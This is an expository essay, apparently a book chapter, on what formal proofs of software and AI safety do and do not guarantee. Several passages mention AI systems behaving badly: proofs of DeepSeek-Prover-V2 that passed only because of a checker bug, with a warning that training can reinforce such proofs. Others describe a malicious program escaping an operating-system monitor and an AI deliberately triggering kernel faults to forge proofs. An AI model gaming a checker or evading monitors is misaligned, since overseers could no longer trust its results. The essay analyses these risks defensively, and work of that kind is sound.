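3. Compile and install this compiler, then restore the original source code.

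The source code of both programs is now clean, but the installed compiler still adds the password and passes both changes on to every new version of itself. A compiler could add a second file to the compressor in the same way. The proof about the compressor's source code would remain valid because it does not cover the machine code.

David A. Wheeler later developed a check for this attack. The customer compiles the compiler's clean source code with an unrelated second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. The customer then compares the output of that second compilation with the suspect compiler bit for bit. If compilation is otherwise reproducible, any difference reveals tampering. The check fails only if the second compiler contains a matching attack.

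Most compiler faults are accidental, but an attacker can exploit them by writing source code that is correct as written and harmful once compiled. These faults are also getting cheaper to find. Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, used AI to search for cases where a compiler produces the wrong machine code. A newer model came out the day after he published, and in preliminary tests it cut the cost of finding each medium- or high-severity bug to perhaps a fifth, though the error bars are very large.

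A compiler can even affect whether Lean accepts a proof. The command `native_decide` proves a statement by compiling and running a calculation, and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that this adds the whole compiler to the trusted base, and that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements. The forum post *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* warns that Rocq plugins have the same effect when they rely on outside calculations without producing a checkable proof.

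### A memory error beneath a verified compressor

Lean-zip, a conversion of zlib into Lean, shows how a fault in a lower layer can affect a verified program. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which Claude searched lean-zip for bugs. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up after learning that the code was verified. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the program almost 106 million times.

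Claude found no memory errors in the compiled Lean code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. The first was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which no theorem covered. An archive records the size of its compressed data, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The second bug was in Lean's run-time library and affected every version of Lean at the time. To store an array of n bytes, the library reserved n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. But 64-bit arithmetic wraps around at 2^64, so for the largest possible n the library computed

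(2^64 − 1) + 24 = 23 (modulo 2^64).

It therefore reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them. An attacker could use a crafted archive to overwrite other data in the program's memory.

The round-trip theorem still holds, because it covers compression and decompression of data smaller than 1 GiB, while the bad request came from the archive reader and was for far more than that. The crashes did disprove the broader claim that lean-zip was free of implementation bugs from end to end. Both came from an unchecked length in the archive. Proving that the reader never requests more bytes than the file contains would have required a fix that prevented both crashes, even with the fault in the run-time library still there.

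Earlier studies found bugs in similar places. According to kirancodes.me, a 2011 test of CompCert, a verified C compiler, found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation stages. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems that run across several computers. None of the bugs were in the protocols that the developers had verified. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where an assumption of the proof was false. In one system, for example, the network could deliver the same message twice, which the proof had not allowed for.

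Fonseca and colleagues also built a testing toolkit that focuses on these boundaries, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Testing is therefore still worthwhile after a proof, and it works best on the assumptions the proof doesn't cover. Whoever writes the proof can list most of those assumptions.

### The operating system and the hardware

Few programs run on a verified operating system. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that a single run of its AI pipeline had found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let a program gain privileges it should not have. The run cost $1.2 million, about $1,270 per flaw, and also generated patches. Until a machine's owner installs such patches, another program on it could use one of these flaws to take control and alter the compressor in memory. Zellic's theorem about an x86 program assumes that this doesn't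 happen. A malicious compressor could also use such a flaw to escape a monitor that relies on the operating system.

Hardware can work as designed and still differ from the model used in a proof. In 2018, researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which affected most processors then in use. To save time, a processor starts executing instructions before it knows whether the program will reach them, and discards the results if the program doesn't. The discarded work still changes which data is in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can work out secret values by measuring how long later reads take. A proof of noninterference based on a processor model without a cache would still be valid, but the secrets could leak.

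Thompson's attack can also work at this level. He warned in the same lecture that a well-installed backdoor in microcode, the instructions inside the processor, would be almost impossible to detect.

### Faults in the proof checkers

A fault in the proof checker is potentially worse than one in the other layers, because it can undermine every theorem at once. Logicians write False for a statement that is never true, and any statement follows from it. A *soundness* fault lets an author get the checker to accept a proof of False, which he can then extend to a proof that his compressor satisfies OneOutput, whatever the compressor does.

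The list of critical soundness bugs in Coq, now called Rocq, goes back to version 8.0. In 2026, people began finding such bugs with AI. In March, a search with Claude found seven in Rocq, whose kernel later checked the proofs about the 123 libraries. On 24 August, Red Hat (2026) logged another, in which a consistency check could stay off while Rocq reported that it was on.

In the most public case, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that Lean's kernel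 had failed to check part of certain definitions.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean. The copy of nanoda was a week old and had an unrelated fault that its developer had since fixed. The disproof exploited both faults. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. The current version of nanoda had neither fault, so Lean (2026) advised anyone checking possibly malicious proofs to keep both programs up to date.

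Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used AI to search the kernel for more faults, and Lean's developers released fixes on 10 and 21 August. The second batch included fixes for two faults in the kernel and one in the run-time library that could corrupt the kernel's memory. De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August, covering the whole hunt for soundness faults.

### Whether a second checker helps

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worth using. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 30 July 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had detected a soundness error that the main kernel had missed. Rechecking a proof also requires the proof assistant to store every step, which takes a lot of memory.

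Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further faults that Selsam's search had found by then. This is good evidence that a second checker can stop a forged proof. It doesn't entirely refute Paulson, because a deliberate search had found these faults, and de Moura does not say that any of them first came to light through nanoda.

According to Lean's release notes, nanoda rejected both false proofs based on one of the August kernel faults but accepted the false proof based on the other. The August fault in the run-time library didn't affect nanoda, which doesn't use that library. So a second checker would have stopped many of the forgeries known by the end of August, but not all.

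Checkers can share faults because their developers work from the same theory and sometimes from the same code. Lean4lean, another checker, had the Collatz fault because its developer had ported that part from the official kernel. Even when two checkers have different faults, an attacker who has found one in each can write a single proof that uses both, as the Collatz disproof did. The chance that both fail on a random proof, which would be one in a trillion if each failed independently on one in a million, doesn't measure this risk.

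Paulson prefers to fix this by putting less in the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for data types defined in terms of themselves, such as lists and trees, and the Collatz fault was in the code that handles a complicated case of these types. Isabelle instead constructs such types from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel. A mistake in the construction may make it fail, but can't produce a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. Paulson admits that this takes tedious work and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though he says it has had far fewer than some other systems. For users who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which have small kernels, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

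### Rechecking in isolation

When Lean processes a file, it can run code from that file in the same process as the kernel. Malicious code could therefore change the kernel's memory, even if the kernel's logic has no faults. The remedy is to export the finished proof and check it in a separate process.

The recipient also has to check that the proof proves the right statement. Rute (2025) proposed a tool for this. One party writes the theorem without a proof, and an untrusted agent returns a version with the proof. The tool then checks that both versions state the same theorem. Lean's developers now recommend a tool of this kind, called comparator, which also restricts the axioms a proof may use.

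Isolation stops only some attacks. Lean's release notes of 10 August list five definite soundness faults, including the one behind the Collatz disproof. Three did not affect comparator users. The other two survived the export, so comparator users needed a second checker, such as nanoda, to catch a false proof.

People don't always take these precautions. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. By mid-November, according to Xena, nobody had systematically run the tests that AI-generated Lean code needs.

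### Checkers with their own proof

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the main response to the two postmortems. Since October, the command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with a stripped-down official kernel. With `--paranoid`, it also runs four other checkers and a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption instead of risking a wrong answer.

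One of the four is con-leche, the first checker for Lean that is written in Lean and comes with a proof of consistency. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the organisation that develops Lean. The theorem states that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, a model assigns a set to every statement, and a proof of the statement corresponds to a member of that set:

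if con-leche accepts p as a proof of S, then [p] ∈ [S].

The set for False is empty, and a proof of False would have to correspond to a member of that set, so con-leche can't accept one. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof, as long as the theorem's assumptions hold.

The first assumption is that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that standard set theory can be translated into the kind of type theory that Lean uses, and that a version of that type theory can be translated back if set theory gains extra axioms about very large infinite sets. Few mathematicians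 would worry much about this assumption, and someone trying to sell a malicious compressor would have little chance of exploiting it.

The second assumption is that the official Lean kernel was right to accept con-leche's proof. This is somewhat circular, since con-leche exists because people found faults in that kernel. But an honest mistake in the consistency proof would go unnoticed only if it happened to trigger one of those faults. If Claude had been malicious, it could have triggered one deliberately, which is a good reason to check the proof with several other kernels too.

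The compiler and run-time library that turn con-leche into a working program also remain in the trusted base. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would have to affect both Lean and Rust in the same way to make both checkers give a wrong result. But if both checkers run on the same operating system and processor, a fault there could still affect both.

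The extra checking takes little time at present. Con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds with eight threads, using 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. De Moura acknowledges that the current method of exporting proofs won't scale to the libraries of a billion lines or more that people are now proposing.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes his earlier attempt to have the checker justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran, instead of proving the checker correct once. That would have given a guarantee for each proof it accepted, but not for the checker as a whole. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people used con-leche to check it.

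### Faults that honest users never meet

Until 2026, people had found very few soundness faults in Lean, despite years of heavy use. That record is reassuring for honest users, who are extremely unlikely to make by accident the kind of mistake that a faulty kernel would accept. According to Lean's September release notes, the three faults fixed on 21 August require deliberately constructed input, so they matter only for proofs from untrusted sources.

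The record is much less reassuring against a malicious author, because he can choose the input, as with the compressor's trigger. He can download the checker the customer uses and have a language model search it for faults for as long as he likes, without anyone seeing the failed attempts. He needs only one false proof that the checker accepts, and nobody is likely to notice anything odd in a proof of 600,000 lines.

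The checkers' maintainers can run the same search, and did so in the summer of 2026. Customers who store the proofs they accept can also recheck them after each fix, an advantage that Paulson's comparison with a spare car leaves out. Rechecking may come too late, though, if the malicious program has already run.

It is less clear whether AI agents would exploit such faults on their own initiative. On 3 December, Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts in which someone made an agent look sneaky. This is one expert's observation, but he is well placed to make it.

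A model can also benefit from a fault without planning to. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a proof-search command report success even though the kernel had not checked a complete proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Nothing indicates that the model was looking for a bug. But training that rewards a model whenever the checker reports success will reinforce such proofs along with valid ones, so the paper recommends using the strictest available checks during training.

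## How "provably safe" is used and misused

People can overstate what a valid proof shows. A well-known dispute of this kind concerned VIPER, a microprocessor that Britain's Ministry of Defence developed in the 1980s for systems whose failure could kill people. Its promoters presented it as the first commercially available microprocessor with a formal specification and a proof that the chip conformed to it.

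### The proof behind VIPER

The designers described VIPER at four levels of detail:

1. a specification of what each instruction does;
2. a state machine that carries out each instruction in a few major steps;
3. a block diagram with the registers, the arithmetic unit and the control logic;
4. a circuit of logic gates, from which manufacturers made the chip.

Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, produced a machine-checked proof that the state machine agrees with the specification. She completed only part of a proof that the block diagram agrees with the specification. The designers relied on simulation to compare the gates with the block diagram.

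Cohn explained in 1989 that such a proof relates one description to another, so it can't cover the physical chip or what the designers had in mind when they wrote the specification. The advertisement therefore got the second part of the claim wrong, because it presented the chip as covered when the completed theorem covered a state machine two levels above the gates.

Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER, sued the Ministry in 1991 for misrepresenting the proof. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no court decided what a seller may call a proof.

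### The older dispute over program proofs

In *Social processes and proofs of theorems and programs* (1979), Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs would never create the trust in programs that they create in mathematical theorems. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, discuss it and use it in their own work. They thought nobody would do this for a program's proof, and imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into a verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They also objected that real programs keep changing and have very complicated specifications.

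In *A Polemical Overreach* (2019), Lipton had mixed feelings about the paper forty years later. He still thought a proof should show why something is true, not merely that it is. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) reconsiders the objections now that AI agents write code that people don't fully understand.

Some of the 1979 objections from DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis have weakened, but the one about specifications is as strong as ever. The typical proof for the 123 open-source libraries has 600,000 lines, thirty times as many as in the 1979 scenario, but nobody needs to read it because a small kernel checks every step. The discussion that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis valued still happens, but it is now mostly about the kernel. Changes to a program are less of a problem than they were, since the agents that optimised the Lean version of zlib restored its proof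 after every edit.

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in 1988 and called program verification impossible in principle. He argued that a proof is about a mathematical object, while a running program is a physical process, so no proof can guarantee what the process will do. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) replies that physicists prove theorems about models of the world all the time, and the theorems make good predictions. In his view, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary.

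The developers of seL4, a verified operating system kernel, make no such claim. They still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it doesn't cover, and the kernel's timing. Fetzer was right that the trusted base includes the hardware, but that is a reason to state what the trusted base includes. Cohn's complaint about exaggerated claims was much more useful to a buyer.

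### The case for provably safe AI

Advocates of provably safe AI want to apply formal proof to the AI itself as well as the code it writes. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that a sufficiently intelligent AI could get around any safeguard that depends on outwitting it, but could not do something mathematically impossible. They proposed hardware that refuses to run a program unless it comes with a proof that it meets requirements set by people. An untrusted AI could find the proofs, because they would be easy to check. Other AI tools would extract understandable algorithms from neural networks so that those algorithms could be verified. Tegmark and Omohundro called this the only path to controllable *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can.

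David Dalrymple and colleagues made a more qualified proposal in 2024, with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that anyone can audit. The certificate may be probabilistic, in which case it has roughly the form

in world model W, the AI satisfies specification S with probability at least 1 − ε.

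This use of "provably safe" specifies the property, the system, the conditions and the allowed error. The world model is part of the trusted base, and most of the debate is about whether anyone can build one that is good enough.

### Dickson's critique and the replies

Andrew Dickson's 2024 post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that we shouldn't expect strong guarantees about what an AI will do in the physical world. A proof about the world needs a model of the relevant part of it and accurate measurements of its current state. Biologists, for instance, have no model of the human body from which anyone could prove that a new virus is harmless. Dickson also doubts that AI will supply such models soon enough to help. A customer can recheck a proof about software on any computer, but a proof about a machine also requires someone to inspect the machine and keep inspecting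 it in case of tampering.

One commenter found Dickson's criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims somewhat reasonable, though very uncharitable. But the commenter objected that Dickson treats Dalrymple's proposal as essentially the same and never engages with it. The objection is fair with respect to the wording of the guarantee, because Dalrymple and colleagues promise safety relative to a model, and pointing out that the model isn't the world doesn't refute that. But a customer wants protection in the world, and Dickson's doubts about where the model will come from apply to both proposals.

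Neural networks pose a separate difficulty. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about", because even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. This is a serious obstacle to verifying the network directly. The speaker also says that if a proof treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers, its conclusions are completely irrelevant. That claim is too strong, because such a proof can still be useful if somebody also bounds the rounding errors.

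Much of the current work does not deal with model weights. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple originally led. Its thesis, in the version Ammann (2026) published in May, starts from the premise that AI agents write software much faster than anyone can verify it. The programme aims to extend formal methods to science, engineering and decision making later. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of its recent funding calls, which is based on the premise that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Funded teams must build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs of their main properties. One team, Keystone, is working on the software that runs language models for customers, where a fault could expose one customer's queries to another who shares the same processor. A proof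 that the software keeps customers isolated from each other would be valuable, even though it would not cover what the model answers.

### Components, conditions and percentages

VIPER's promoters presented a theorem about part of the chip's design as if it covered the whole chip, and sellers of software can do the same. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) concerns Cryspen, the company whose ML-KEM specification had differed from the standard. In February 2026, Symbolic Software published five new vulnerabilities in three of Cryspen's cryptographic libraries. Symbolic Software quotes Cryspen as responding a week later that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

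Both companies could be right, because a library can contain verified and unverified code. Cryspen's statement covers only the verified parts, but a customer who installs the library is exposed to bugs in all of it. The statement also doesn't specify which properties the proofs establish. It is of little use unless the verified files and theorems were listed before anyone looked for bugs. Otherwise the company could respond to each new bug by saying that the affected code never counted as verified.

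It is just as easy to drop a theorem's conditions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends formal verification because it guarantees that AI systems and their infrastructure "behave exactly as intended", with certain security properties holding "under all possible conditions", though it acknowledges that verification can't eliminate all risks. A theorem covers only the conditions in its model. The no-crash theorems for the 123 libraries, for example, don't cover programs with several threads. "As intended" is also too strong, because a proof can only show that a program meets its specification. Most of the accepted programs that Vempaty and colleagues examined had specifications that required nothing in particular of the result.

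Other claims present a measured success rate as if it were a proof. *Emergent Formal Verification* (2026) describes a tool that checks several kinds of AI output with Z3, an automatic solver. The paper reports 100% accuracy on 135 test cases, and in the same conclusion recommends formal verification because it gives guarantees that testing cannot. The solver may well prove something about each output, but the accuracy figure comes from testing whether the tool as a whole gives the right verdict. If the 135 cases were a random sample of the cases the tool will face, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 2.2% with 95% confidence. That bound doesn't apply if the tool's developers chose the cases.

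Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks work in a similar way. Amazon released them to customers in August 2025, promising "up to 99% verification accuracy". The customer supplies a document, such as a company's leave policy, and a language model helps turn it into logical rules. When a chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the answer into logic, and a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

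Suppose employees get 20 days of leave after a year's service, and one writes that she has worked there for 14 weeks. If the translation records 14 months, the solver's proof that she gets 20 days will be valid, but the answer will be wrong. The solver's step is proved, while the translation's accuracy can only be measured. The 99% covers both steps together, and "up to" makes it a best case. Accuracy also depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. If 99% of a chatbot's answers are right, a checker that passes every answer has 99% accuracy and catches no mistakes.

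Amazon's researchers later published a more informative figure, more than 99% "soundness", which they explain as a very low rate of accepting answers that don't follow from the rules. The result is impressive, but this is a new sense of "soundness", since in logic a sound analysis never makes such mistakes. The "certified accuracy" of a classifier can cause similar confusion because it combines a theorem about small edits with a measurement of correct labels. Sahoo's December 2025 preprint claims in its title to unmask malicious behaviour "provably", but its abstract reports high false positive rates.

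### A solver's answer and an actual program

Blain and Noiseux (2026) call *Broken by Default* a formal verification study of AI-written code. They gave 500 programming tasks to each of seven language models and ran their own tool, COBALT, on the resulting 3,500 programs. It found a vulnerability in 55.8% of them and classed 1,055 findings as "formally proven". They also founded the company behind COBALT.

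Their main example is a line of C that reserves memory for n whole numbers:

`int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));`

Each number takes four bytes. If the computer multiplies in 32 bits, the result wraps around at 2^32, so a very large n can make the program reserve far too little memory. COBALT looks for lines of this form that have no check on n. It then asks Z3 whether some 32-bit value of n satisfies

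n × 4 < n (modulo 2^32).

Z3 finds a value of n that causes an overflow, such as 2^30 + 1. Four times that is 2^32 + 4, which wraps around to 4 in 32-bit arithmetic. The program would reserve room for one number and might then write more than a billion.

The values Z3 finds are called a *satisfying assignment*, and here the assignment proves a fact about arithmetic. The formula lets n be any 32-bit number and contains nothing else from the program. Z3 therefore gives the same answer for every program with such a line, including one that only ever calls it with n = 10. To prove that the program is exploitable, someone would have to establish the second of these statements, whereas Z3 established the first:

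there is an n for which 4n wraps around;

there is an input for which the program reaches this line with such an n and then writes past the end of the memory it reserved.

A bounded model checker can establish the second kind of statement, because its formula includes every step the program takes. COBALT's assignment gives only one number, and the rest of its result comes from the pattern search.

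The formula may not match the machine. On most current computers, `sizeof` produces a 64-bit number, so C does the multiplication in 64 bits. With n = 2^30 + 1, the program requests 4,294,967,300 bytes, which is the right amount. The assignment would still be useful on a 32-bit machine, or in a program that first stores the product in a 32-bit variable.

Blain and Noiseux ran code for seven selected findings, using a small program written to trigger each one, and confirmed six. This is good evidence about those six under the test conditions. Only four of the seven concerned memory errors. The others were a weakly hashed password, a database attack, and a file-path attack that Python blocked. Because the researchers picked the seven themselves, the success rate can't be extended to all 1,055 findings.

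The comparison with other tools has the same weakness. In an earlier set of 90 "proven" findings, six established tools together missed 88. Blain and Noiseux treat these as failures, but a tool that reports an overflow only when it can trace a large n from an attacker's input may have been right not to report them. They also conclude that only solver-based verification can establish whether such code is exploitable. Their own crashes are a counterexample, because crashing a program on a known input shows, without any solver, that the program is faulty.

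Leaving out the check on n in the AI-written code is still bad practice, and when the researchers showed the models 89 of their own flagged programs, the models called 70 of them vulnerable. The study supports the claim that language models often write code with this risky pattern, but not the claim that the 1,055 findings are proven exploits.

### A theorem about guardrails

Claims that safety is impossible need the same scrutiny. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) applies a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the guardrails meant to stop a chatbot from answering dangerous requests. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced the result in June 2026 as a proof that some prompt can get past the guardrails of any AI system.

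Let Γ be the set of prompts that a policy deems unacceptable and blocks. Vassilev's theorem states that for any checker of proofs there is a truth related to Γ that the checker can never confirm. The truth he uses has the form

every program that outputs x is longer than n bits,

where x is a prompt in Γ. The argument goes back to Gregory Chaitin in 1974. Suppose the checker could confirm such a statement for a very large n. A short program could then go through all prompts in Γ and all possible proofs until it found one, and output that x. The program needs to contain n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed amount of code. For large n it is therefore much shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement it found.

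This argument shows that a checker can't always prove how hard a prompt is to compress. It doesn't show that a guardrail can't recognise the prompt as unacceptable. Suppose a policy blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so Vassilev's argument applies, and for large n no checker can confirm the statement for any of them. Yet a one-line filter blocks them all. Γ contains only prompts that the policy blocks, so nothing in it can evade the policy. The short program in the proof must also recognise the members of Γ, although the broader conclusion is that guardrails can't do this.

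A word filter is a poor guardrail because an attacker can ask about bombs without using the word "bomb". The theorem's assumptions don't address this gap between the policy and the harm its author wanted to prevent.

Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. These systems have finitely many possible prompts, so a table with the right verdict for each one exists in principle. Nobody could ever build it, but the obstacle is limited resources, not incompleteness.

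NIST quotes Vassilev as saying that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust. Taken literally, this is false, because no prompt can defeat a single guardrail that refuses every prompt, though a chatbot with that guardrail would be useless. A worthwhile impossibility theorem would have to define "useful" and then show that a chatbot can't be both robust and useful.

Vassilev may still be right that attackers will keep finding ways around the guardrails of real chatbots. The many successful attacks he cites are better evidence for this than the theorem is. That evidence alone makes it sensible to follow his advice to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

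### A theorem about verifiably safe AGI

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) starts from Rice's theorem, which rules out a single perfect verifier for all programs. The paper defines a verifier as an algorithm that must judge every program, and a general AI as one that can carry out any computation and modify itself without restriction. It concludes that a system can't be both genuinely general and persistently certifiable as safe.

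The conclusion needs a stronger statement than the one Rice proved:

- Rice: no verifier is right about every program.
- Needed: for every general AI, no verifier can establish that it is safe.

A company that builds an AI needs a proof only about its own program, which it can design to make the proof easier. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check a fixed, finite system, though it may take far too long in the worst case. He then cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds in all finite systems. But that theorem also concerns all systems at once, so it doesn't rule out a proof about one company's program.

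He asks about all of them because a self-modifying AI might turn into any of them. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every starting program, whether the next modification will change its safety status. The proof assumes that the modification process turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He infers from this that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep its certificate.

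A compressor running inside a fixed wrapper shows why this doesn't follow. The wrapper opens the input and output files and gives the compressor no other file access. The compressor can rewrite itself every night in any way, as long as it can't alter the wrapper. Its behaviour may never stop changing, and its code can be arbitrarily general. OneOutput always holds, because every version has to write through the same wrapper. The modifications never turn a safe version into an unsafe one, so the theorem doesn't apply.

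Gumbau Mezquita counts restrictions of this kind as a sacrifice of generality, but here the compressor loses only access to other files, which the customer wanted to forbid. For vaguer properties, such as never harming anyone, nobody knows how to build a wrapper or even write the specification. That is a good reason to doubt that we will soon have verifiably safe AGI, and it has little to do with Rice's theorem.

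The paper also proves that a verifier can go on passing a system that violates the safety property at every stage, if the verifier examines a finite set of inputs and must pass any system that behaves well on them. This is a precise statement of the problem with testing. The theorem doesn't apply to a verifier that rejects some systems that behave well on the inputs it examines, but the paper says such a verifier provides no ground for trust. By that standard, nobody could trust the Linux eBPF verifier, which rejects many harmless programs. Those rejections annoy programmers but don't let an unsafe program through.

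Gumbau Mezquita has established that no single algorithm can always correctly decide whether an arbitrary self-modifying system will stay safe. That matters to a regulator who must rule every system companies submit either safe or unsafe. A regulator who can reject a system that comes without a safety proof is in a much better position.

### A headline rewritten

Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reported Anthropic's October results under a headline that had Claude verifying 123 open-source libraries. The article itself is more careful, and refers to security properties of the libraries' compiled code. A reader who saw only the headline could reasonably think that the libraries had no bugs left, when the theorems cover particular test programs that call some of each library's functions. An accurate version is longer:

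The guarantee covers RISC-V builds of 239 single-threaded test programs for 123 open-source libraries, some of them patched. If Rocq's kernel and the models of the processor and of Linux are correct, each program finishes without a memory error or a failed assertion on any input smaller than 64 MB.
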